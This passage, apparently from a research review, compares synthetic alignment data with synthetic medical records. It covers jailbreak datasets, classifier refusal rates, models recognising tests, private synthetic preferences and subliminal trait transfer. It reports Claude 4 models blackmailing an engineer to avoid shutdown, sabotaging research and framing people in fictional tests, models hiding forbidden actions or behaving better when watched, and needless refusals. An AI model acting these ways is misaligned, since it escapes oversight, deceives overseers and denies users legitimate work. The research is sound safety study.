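Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average number in each group of variations, and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones. If none of 1,000 independent prompts causes a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.3%. With 294, the limit is roughly 1%.

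Real events can help developers decide which prompts to generate. *SSP-Bench* (2026) gave its generator reports of real AI incidents and told it to keep prompts short, as real users do. WildTeaming's generator combines techniques from real users' prompts. Both approaches help with dangers that someone has already recorded.

### Models trained on generated attacks

WildTeaming fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300,000 general examples without refusals, then tried adding different safety data. It tested the resulting models on new attacks from its own generator and on a separate collection of human-written attacks.

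| Safety data added | Successful attacks, generated test | Successful attacks, human-written test | Refusals of harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| Generated, harmful and harmless | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Generated, harmful only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Without safety data in training, human-written and generated attacks worked about equally often, so the generated test wasn't much easier to begin with. After training on the full generated dataset, human-written attacks succeeded about eight times as often as generated ones. A developer who ran only the generated test would think the model much safer than it was. But the human-written attacks are mostly reusable templates that people shared, not a random sample of what attackers try.

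Generated data still protected the model better than the older public datasets did, even though these included prompts from the same human-written collection. This doesn't prove that generated prompts are better than real ones, because the responses differed too. *WildTeaming* suggests that many responses in the older data may have been only the better of two poor options. A cleaner experiment would pair real and generated prompts with responses of the same quality and train one model on each set, but nobody seems to have published one. Some developers combine the sources. *WildGuard* (2024), for example, trains a safeguard classifier on generated prompts, real users' prompts and prompts written by annotators.

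### Needless refusals

The last column of the table covers 250 harmless requests written to look like attacks. The model trained only on generated harmful prompts refused more than half of them. It refused 10.0% of the plainly worded harmless requests in another test, only slightly more than the 8.4% refused by the model trained without safety data. Yet it let through more than a third of the human-written attacks.

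The model refused harmless prompts written in the generator's style and answered harmful prompts written in another style, as we would expect if it had learned to recognize the generator's style. It probably trained on fewer safety examples than the model that received the full dataset, which could explain part of its weakness against human-written attacks.

Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated the problem, cutting refusals to 1.6%. So the direct cause was that every training prompt in the attack style had been harmful. Human-written attacks without harmless counterparts could teach a model the same shortcut. Real users may see a refusal rate above 1.6%, because the same generator wrote the harmless lookalikes for both training and testing.

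HaloGuard's developers apply this remedy to every harmful subcategory by generating harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Their report describes freely generated prompts as "lexically clean and stylistically uniform," which would make them easy for a filter to recognize. The smaller version of their filter wrongly blocks 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven outside benchmarks and misses 9.5% of harmful ones.

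Making prompts more realistic may not remove every trace of their origin. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) studied models trained to imitate chatbot users. A classifier was about 76% accurate at identifying which of two chat collections such a model had trained on, compared with 50% by chance.

### Refusals in real traffic

Anthropic's safeguard classifiers are a rare case in which we can see how a system trained largely on generated data performs with real users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a model generate requests and responses for each. They translated and paraphrased these for variety, and had a model write attacks from descriptions of known techniques. To balance the data, they added harmless examples from contractors, but none from Claude's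 users.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The versions cover different dangers and use different thresholds, so the table shows what is achievable but does not isolate the effect of any one change.

| Version | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|
| First prototype | About 44% |
| Improved version for the same dangers | About 1.74% |
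| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Earlier design, rebuilt for the follow-up | 0.073% |
| Final version in the follow-up | 0.050% |

People spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype without finding a method that worked on all ten dangerous questions. But it refused 44% of requests, which would have made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately made it strict, so generated data isn't the only cause of the refusals. They reduced refusals by adding many more kinds of harmless content to their list, varying the data further and resetting the thresholds.

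They chose those thresholds partly with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. For the chemical weapons version, they allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations. On real traffic, refusals then rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations they checked. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and these refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. A classifier trained on generated data can therefore have a predictable refusal rate if developers calibrate it on real conversations, even old ones.

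A low average refusal rate can still mean many refusals for a small group. Suppose one conversation in 200 is about chemistry or biology, and all of the final version's refusals fall there. Refusing 0.05% of all traffic then means refusing 10% of those conversations, although some of the refusals will be correct. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased needless refusals more for chemistry questions.

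Some recent models also refuse many harmless biology requests. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of harmless biological sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, but it also refused no toxins. Many things besides generated training data could explain these differences, including deliberate policy.

### Models that recognize a test

A classifier could recognize one generator's synthetic patients about 97% of the time. Being recognized doesn't change a patient record, but a model in a safety test may recognize that a prompt is synthetic, and it could then behave better than it would with real users.

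*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model did better than its older ones. The models' judgments depended partly on which model had written the replies in the real conversations, since all 12 found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. A test of this kind can therefore partly measure writing style.

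These models were asked to look for tests, and a model might not check for them unprompted. But the distinction also exists in models' internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read this activity separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Williams and colleagues measured both what GPT-5.2 could detect when asked and what it mentioned unprompted in its reasoning.

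| Source of conversations | Labeled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |

AI-written prompts can't be the only reason the model recognized tests, because people write the AIME problems. The model relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, so having people write the tests wouldn't by itself make them look real.

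Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better, but it may also behave worse if it believes that nothing in the test is real.

### Tests built from real conversations

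Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by starting from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real use.

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate that OpenAI later measured. The worst was for using web search as a calculator, which was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. Assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many rates hardly changed. The method predicted larger changes better than this assumption did.

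Conversations in which a model uses other software are harder to reproduce, because the model needs realistic results from each program it runs. Williams and colleagues had another model invent those results, then asked a judge model to pick the real conversation from each pair. The judge initially picked the simulated conversation only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past results, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A version of the test that distinguished synthetic patients from real ones can therefore also help developers improve a simulation.

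Outsiders can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the forecasts with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by about a factor of three on average, and by far more for failures involving tool use and long tasks, which are rare in those older chats.

Real conversations are also a poor way to find very rare dangerous failures. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure must occur at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Developers still need deliberately written prompts to test for anything rarer, and Williams and colleagues recommend keeping such tests for that purpose.

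### A verdict on each failure

**Rare-case loss** applies only partly to AI-generated red-team prompts. Without guidance, generators do repeat successful attacks, but developers can ask for prompts about any danger they know of, while a hospital can't do the same for a diagnosis missing from its records. The prompts probably miss dangers that nobody has listed and techniques that nobody has recorded. It is still unknown whether those gaps make trained models less safe.

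Artifacts do carry over to alignment training. A model trained on attacks generated without privacy noise learned to refuse harmless requests in the same style. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data largely fixed the problem.

**Overstated test results** are the synthetic-data failure that carries over most clearly. WildTeaming's model did much better against attacks from its own generator than against attacks written by people. Models that recognize when they are being tested can make the overstatement worse, but this has a different cause and also affects tests written by people.

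Drift should be a bigger problem here than in medicine, because attackers adapt to defenses, while synthetic records don't change the diseases they describe. After the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, further testing uncovered two new kinds of attack that could get past them, and Cunningham and colleagues had to redesign the system. They suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve it further. Developers could measure drift directly by testing a fixed classifier on real attacks collected each month after its training data was generated.

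## What happened when private synthetic data was used for alignment training?

Some alignment data is privacy-driven synthetic data, because developers want to learn from users without exposing what they typed. In the two main studies, models trained on such data did almost as well as models trained on the real data, or better. But much of that performance came from the public models that wrote the answers, and neither study separately checked what happened to rare instructions or minority preferences.

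### Synthetic instructions in place of real ones

People include private information in their messages to chatbots. Developers may show these messages to paid annotators, and a model trained on them can later repeat them. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Kairouz and colleagues replaced such messages with synthetic ones. They started with 180,000 instructions that real users had typed into a public chatbot site.

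First, they trained LLaMA 13B, an open language model, to write similar instructions. To protect privacy, they capped each instruction's influence on the model and added noise, which gave an epsilon of 5.94. They then sampled a million synthetic instructions from the model.

Next, they filtered the million synthetic instructions so that the mix of topics matched the real one. They sorted the synthetic instructions into 1,000 groups by meaning and counted each real instruction as a vote for the nearest group. They added noise to the vote counts, then drew from each group in proportion to its count until they had 180,000 instructions. If Python questions got 3% of the votes, they made up about 3% of the final set. The filter added very little to the privacy loss, raising the total epsilon only to 5.98.

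The group with the most votes contained questions about Python, while the one with the fewest included Thai and Chinese text, although the researchers had kept only English instructions for training. So the filter also removed some of the generator's artifacts.

### How much the filter recovers

GPT-3.5 answered every instruction, real or synthetic, and Yu and colleagues trained copies of LLaMA 7B on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 then compared the copies' responses with those of other models. The table's first two columns use 800 unseen instructions from the chatbot site. The first column shows the comparison with a model trained on FLAN, a public collection of older language tasks, and the second shows the comparison with the model trained on real instructions. The third column shows the comparison with an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval's public test prompts.

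| Training instructions | Against FLAN model | Against real-data model | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no privacy noise | 68.9% | 50% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, unfiltered | 62.7% | 44.2% | 70.2% |
| Synthetic, filtered | 67.8% | 48.0% | 71.6% |
| Real, with privacy noise | 60.7% | – | 64.9% |

The filter recovers about four-fifths of the loss in the first column, two-thirds in the second and one-third in the third. It probably helps less on AlpacaEval because it matches the topics of the chatbot site, and AlpacaEval's prompts come from elsewhere. But with about 800 prompts per test, chance can easily move a win rate by a point or two.

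Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the synthetic instructions resembled real ones, using a score called MAUVE that is close to 1 for a good match. The filter closed 80% of the gap between the private generator and one trained without noise when MAUVE grouped texts by meaning, and 46% when it compared word frequencies. The first figure overstates the improvement because the filter and that version of MAUVE group texts in nearly the same way, using embeddings from the same family of models.

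The filter may also need a good generator, because it can only choose from what the generator has written. In *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried the filter on instructions from the same site, using two generators about a hundredth the size of LLaMA 13B. They trained small models on the synthetic instructions and tested how often the models correctly predicted the next word of a real instruction. At an epsilon of 4, filtering changed accuracy from 18.8% to 18.7% with one generator and from 15.9% to 16.3% with the other.

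### Who wrote the answers

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote good answers to both real and synthetic instructions. A model trained on GPT-3.5's answer to a slightly unrealistic question about Python still learns how GPT-3.5 explains Python. The result is relevant to developers because they also often use a strong model to write training answers, but this setup makes flaws in the synthetic instructions less likely to affect the result.

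Tan and colleagues' test is harsher because no stronger model supplies the answers. Small models trained on real instructions without noise predicted 28.9% of next words correctly. Those trained on synthetic instructions from the best private generator predicted 22.9%, and those trained on real instructions with noise added during training predicted only 13.3%.

In both studies, training on private synthetic data beat noisy training on real data but not ordinary training on real data. In Yu and colleagues' study, noisy training had to protect the answers as well as the instructions, and they suspect this hurt the results because answers are much longer. Once the instructions are synthetic, GPT-3.5 can answer them without access to any private data, and the final training needs no noise.

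### Synthetic preferences

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe a method called DPPrefSyn that learns people's preferences privately and applies them to new responses. It works as follows:

1. Take each real preference pair and turn both responses, together with their prompt, into embeddings. Subtract the rejected embedding from the chosen one to get a list of numbers, d, that describes what the person preferred.
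2. Shorten each list to 20 numbers and sort the lists into five clusters, adding privacy noise at both steps. One cluster might favor brief answers and another detailed ones.
3. For each cluster, train a simple reward model with privacy noise. It learns 20 weights, θ, and uses θ·d as the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model.
4. Have a public model, LLaMA-7B-chat, write five responses to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, pick a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and let its reward model score the responses. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a new preference pair.

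The final dataset contains no private text. Real people's preferences enter it only through the reward models, the clusters and the method for shortening the lists.

### What the 37% baseline was

Gao and Yang tested the method on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human judgments about which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. They first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's replies with the ones people had preferred.

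| Training data | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Real, epsilon of 2 | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Real, no noise | 32.0% | 38.7% |
| Synthetic, epsilon of 2 | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| Synthetic, no noise | 56.0% | 57.5% |

At an epsilon of 2, Gao and Yang report 56.48% for a model trained on synthetic data and 37.02% for one trained on real data with privacy noise. Removing the noise raises the real-data score only to 38.72%, so noise explains less than a tenth of the gap.

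Most of the gap existed before DPO, since the synthetic-data model already led by more than 23 points after imitation alone. It had imitated LLaMA-7B-chat, while the other model had imitated replies from an older chatbot. Gao and Yang also attribute this early lead to LLaMA-7B-chat being the stronger model. The private reward models helped choose which of LLaMA-7B-chat's responses the synthetic-data model imitated.

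They then tried to rule out that the advantage came entirely from the model that wrote the responses, using OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by people. At an epsilon of 4, the baseline trained on real data won 6.1% of comparisons. When LLaMA-7B-chat wrote the baseline's responses too, the baseline won 9.5%. DPPrefSyn won 11.9% with its usual public prompts and 10.4% with OpenAssistant's prompts. With the same prompts and the same model writing the responses, DPPrefSyn's advantage is only 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 of the 712 test prompts. Even then, only the baseline had privacy noise in its final training.

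A better control would keep DPPrefSyn's prompts and responses but replace the private reward models with a public one. If the trained model did equally well, the private preferences would have added little. Private preferences may matter more for summarization, where DPO on the synthetic pairs raised the win rate from 62.5% to 68.5% at an epsilon of 2.

### The generator can reverse the result

Gao and Yang also tried two newer generators and trained three newer models. These are the win rates on OpenAssistant after DPO, with an epsilon of 4 for both synthetic datasets.

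| Model trained | Real data, epsilon of 4 | Real data, no noise | Synthetic, written by Qwen | Synthetic, written by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.9% | 59.4% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.1% | 33.9% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.8% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

Synthetic data outperforms real data for all three models when Qwen generates the responses, but when Llama generates them, it does worse for two of the three, even compared with real data with privacy noise. The real preferences were the same each time, so the choice of public generator can determine whether synthetic data appears better than real data. Privacy noise also has a larger effect here than it did for Pythia, lowering Llama-3-8B's result by 13 points when it trained on real data.

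Neither study had people evaluate the trained models. This matters more for Gao and Yang's study, because judge models have biases about style and the study's synthetic and real datasets contain responses by different writers. In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, every model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, so a judge model's bias toward GPT-3.5's style should affect them about equally.

### What happens to rare instructions

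Yu and colleagues removed many unusual instructions before the experiment began. They kept the 780,000 English conversations from a set of one million, then dropped any that contained redacted names or that a moderation tool had flagged as inappropriate. This left about 500,000. The flagged requests include many that safety training most needs to cover, so the study doesn't test whether private generation preserves them.

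Private training should make rare instructions harder to learn. *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022), which tested an earlier version of this recipe, warns that strong privacy makes rare patterns unlikely to appear in the output. A tight cap on each instruction's influence also weakens long instructions most, because they would otherwise change the model more. Yu and colleagues found that this made the generator write shorter instructions, and they loosened the cap to reduce the effect.

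The filter can't restore a missing topic. Suppose 5 of the 180,000 real instructions are about warfarin, and the generator never mentions it. Those five votes go to the nearest group, perhaps general questions about medicines, and the filter adds a few more of those. Even if the generator does cover warfarin and it gets its own group, privacy noise can wipe out such a small count. With Yu and colleagues' settings, the filter has a 31% chance of dropping the whole group.

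*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a different method and did compare rare texts with common ones. It classed a text as infrequent if fewer than 100 others were close to it in meaning. In one collection of instructions, infrequent texts were farther from the nearest synthetic text than frequent ones were. Even among frequent texts, those with fewer close neighbors were farther from the synthetic data.

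Bao and colleagues deliberately avoid rare texts to protect the people who wrote them, so other methods may lose fewer of them. Their main scores count only frequent texts and therefore can't show how many rare ones were lost. On conversations from the chatbot site that Yu and colleagues used, the basic version of the method produced a synthetic text near 74% to 86% of the frequent texts, depending on the privacy level.

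### Preference training as a way to make private text

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses alignment methods to produce private synthetic data, rather than using such data for alignment. In its system, POPri, a language model writes ten texts for each prompt. Each user's device scores how similar the texts are to that user's private text, and the server combines the scores, with noise added. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring text to one with a middling score.

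A small model trained on POPri's output at an epsilon of 1 correctly predicted 68.6% of next words in biology abstracts. The same model scored 60.6% without this training and 72.2% when trained on the real abstracts without noise. Even good private text was therefore less useful than real text for training a model to predict real writing.

POPri's scoring also favors typical text. If x is the embedding of a synthetic text, e₁, …, eₙ are the embeddings of n private texts, and all have length 1, the average similarity is

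(x · e₁ + x · e₂ + … + x · eₙ) / n = x · ē

where ē is the average private embedding. The best score goes to the text that points most nearly toward the average, even if few people write anything like it. A group that supplies 1% of the private texts has only 1% of the weight in that average.

In one run of 20 rounds, the synthetic texts spread out to resemble the real ones, matched them best in round 7, and later bunched together again. Hou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The theory of repeated selection toward a fixed target also predicts this bunching. Hou and colleagues warn that if the public model writes only English, a user who writes in Spanish has to score texts that are all irrelevant, and may reinforce a model that doesn't help them.

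### What happens to minority preferences

DPPrefSyn can preserve minority preferences better than a single judge model. It picks clusters in proportion to their size, so a cluster with 30% of the real preferences is used to label about 30% of the new pairs. A judge that always followed the majority's preferences would label none of the pairs according to the minority's.

Small clusters get no such protection, because Gao and Yang discard any cluster with less than a ninth of the data (about 17,900 comparisons in Anthropic-HH) to limit the privacy loss. The privacy guarantee therefore directly removes rare cases. A distinctive minority taste could disappear this way, though a discarded cluster isn't necessarily a group of people, since one person's choices can fall into several clusters.

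Disagreement within a cluster also disappears. The reward model always picks the response with the higher score, even if it predicts that only 65% of people would agree. Gao and Yang drop pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted split of 62–38. The remaining pairs all enter the dataset as clear wins for the higher-scoring response.

They tested whether the clusters match real differences in taste, but with simulated people. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer for a schoolchild and one for a PhD student, and the clustering separated the two sets of preferences almost perfectly. The test had no privacy noise and didn't check whether a model trained on the resulting data would satisfy either group.

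## Where does the comparison with synthetic records break down?

Synthetic records are meant to copy a population, while alignment data is meant to teach chosen behavior. The model that writes alignment data was trained on much of the internet, whereas a generator of synthetic records has little information beyond one table. Most alignment data also contains no privacy noise, and the model trained on it may learn a principle that it can apply to cases missing from the data. Each of these differences weakens some predictions from synthetic records, but only under certain conditions. Alignment data can also fail in a way that accuracy tests for synthetic records wouldn't predict, because a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait.

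### Copying people and choosing behavior

A hospital wants heart attacks to be as common among its synthetic patients as among its real ones, but a developer wants a chatbot to be rude less often than people are. If rude replies disappear from the training data, that is a result the developer intended.

Yuan and colleagues show mathematically that preference training moves a model away from human behavior by design. Suppose 80% of people would answer a question briefly and 20% thoroughly, but readers prefer the thorough answer three to one. A model that imitates people perfectly starts with odds of 1 to 4 for a thorough answer. If β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, training triples those odds to 3 to 4, so the model answers thoroughly 43% of the time. It would stay at 20% only if readers liked both answers equally.

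Preferences could pull an unnatural model back toward human behavior, but only if people rewarded each kind of answer according to how much the model underuses it. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people do this. They built scores that almost always distinguished human-written answers from a model's. The same scores barely predicted which answers people preferred, and did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length.

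A developer can't judge generated responses by how closely they resemble what people would write. Prompts, however, should resemble what users actually type, because the trained model has to handle it. If no prompt mentions warfarin, the prompts have a gap, whatever behavior the developer has chosen. Preference labels should also match people's preferences unless the developer has deliberately overruled them. Without a written description of the intended behavior, a developer could excuse any departure from those preferences as deliberate.

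### Knowledge from outside the seed data

A Bayesian network fitted to a hospital's table can't produce a disease that the table lacks, but a language model can, and it can also expand a small amount of text into a large and varied dataset. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and had Claude list about a hundred types of document that might discuss it, such as blog posts and podcasts. Claude then split these into several thousand subtypes, including a French podcast known for doubting AI progress, and wrote several documents for each. With other kinds of documents and some fictional stories, the collection grew to over 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

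Synthetic rows fitted to a table add no information about the population, but the model-generated training documents contain much that isn't in the constitution, drawn from Claude's earlier training. Developers can also use that knowledge by asking Claude to write prompts about rare dangers.

Data written by a language model also reflects the model's habits. Kutasov and colleagues told Claude to avoid seven names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily, to reduce repetition. Claude wrote many system prompts (instructions that set up a conversation) that began with "You are". Its imaginary users introduced themselves by name and wrote long, tidy messages with more background than a real person would give. A language model is less likely than a record generator to leave out a requested topic, but it can still add artifacts like these.

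### Little or no privacy noise

Alignment data has no privacy noise added, so it shouldn't have the errors that noise causes in synthetic records, such as imaginary patients in cells that should be empty. But noise is only one of four reasons rare cases get lost, and Jiang and colleagues' hospital generators lost many rare diagnoses without it.

Many synthetic records also have no added noise. Zhao and colleagues examined papers from three major AI conferences and found that at one, ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or a simulated attack. The absence of noise is therefore a weaker distinction between alignment data and synthetic records than one might expect. Developers also add noise when they generate alignment data from private conversations, as Yu and colleagues did.

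### Learning a principle from a few cases

A classifier trained on patient records usually needs records of patients similar to the one it is assessing. A language model might learn from one ethical dilemma how to behave in a very different one. If so, gaps in its training data would matter less. *Teaching Claude Why* tests this kind of generalization in unusual detail.

In earlier tests using fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

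Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, and the good behavior it learned there didn't fully carry over to situations where it could act. They think the model then fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

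They then tried several kinds of generated training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Added training data | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude also explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
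| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Claude behaved well in every example in the second row, yet training on them had little effect. For the third row, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote its responses, for example that it was deeply opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses contained more ethical reasoning, which seems to explain the improvement, since the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples.

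In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude has nothing to gain. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number, says that the people responsible should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. This dataset worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, though it contained 28 times less text.

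The quality of the responses mattered far more than the realism of the prompts. To create the advice data, Claude rewrote its prompts to improve them and its responses to fit the constitution more closely. Misbehavior was 2% without the prompt rewrites, which is within the margin of error, and 19% without the response rewrites. Unnatural prompts therefore did little harm here, although the test scenarios were fictional too.

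### Results beyond the original test

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in that audit. Among Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on similar dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The experiment is better evidence than this comparison because the two released models differ in many other ways.

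In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by ordinary chats, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The gains from this kind of training persisted after later reinforcement learning. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to existing safety prompts produced a small improvement.

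The advice data was closer to the test than it looks. The researchers generated it from a summary of the problem, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. The data therefore trained the model on the relevant principle, but in the role of an adviser. The researchers also tried many versions of their data, and the best score out of many is usually due partly to luck. The audit is a partial check on this, but it is automated, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

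Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey states that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

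The two accounts are compatible because *Teaching Claude Why* reports the best of many methods, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization in two cases, from chats to tool use and from similar dilemmas to the audit.

Other evidence is also mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Generalizing this way is probably easier than generalizing from giving advice to acting alone, because the new tests seem to cover the same ten problems.

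Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on generated documents about how the models should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents used in the first stage. Alignment data that is enough for one model might therefore leave serious gaps in another. Developers have some reason to expect missing cases to do less damage here than in synthetic records, but they still need to test those cases.

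### Passing on a trait through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a failure that has little to do with missing cases or inaccurate data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
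3. Delete any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student sometimes chose cats, although no one reading its training data would have found any mention of them.

Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student began as the same model, but not when they started from different random weights. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let d be the small change in the model's weights that made the teacher love cats. For any training example, let g be the list of numbers that describes how the model's output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

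Δw = η · (g·d) · g

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved toward the teacher, multiply this change by d:

Δw · d = η · (g·d)²

Because a square can't be negative, each small step moves the student toward the teacher or has no effect in that direction, whether the example is about cats or numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its g differs from the teacher's, and the result can be negative. In other words, both models must link a bias to the same changes in output, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues.

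### How far the effect extends

Later work has found that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They measured the share of students whose preference for that animal exceeded the highest value among comparison students, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. In the table, chance alone would rarely produce a share above 5%.

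| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some of the signal was also in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in one model family and at most 36% in another. A developer who counted the numbers could therefore notice something odd about the data, but couldn't learn of the teacher's preference for elephants from the counts.

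Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A student's preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% when it had the same system prompt in training and testing, but was only 13% when the researchers removed the prompt for testing. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so it can't only be a side effect of LoRA. Because the effect depends on the prompt, a developer who tests with the wrong system prompt could miss a trait that users later encounter.

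Ordinary text may carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers do. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Blank and colleagues' result on caving to users looks like an example, because Olmo 3 acquired the habit from other companies' models even though their responses didn't show it. This is the closest case in real alignment data, and the models didn't need to share a starting point.

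### Traits in labels and scores

A judge model can pass on a trait to a student model even if the student is never trained on text the judge wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), training a student on labels from a judge that favored an animal increased the student's preference for that animal, while training on the same labels in reverse decreased it. The effect was weak in the small model tested, but in some cases it grew in a second round of training.

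In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found the same kind of transfer through scores alone. Their students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge that had been made to prefer one animal. They compared each student with a matched student whose judge preferred a different animal. Of 48 experimental designs, two failed a validity check, and 17 showed transfer at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

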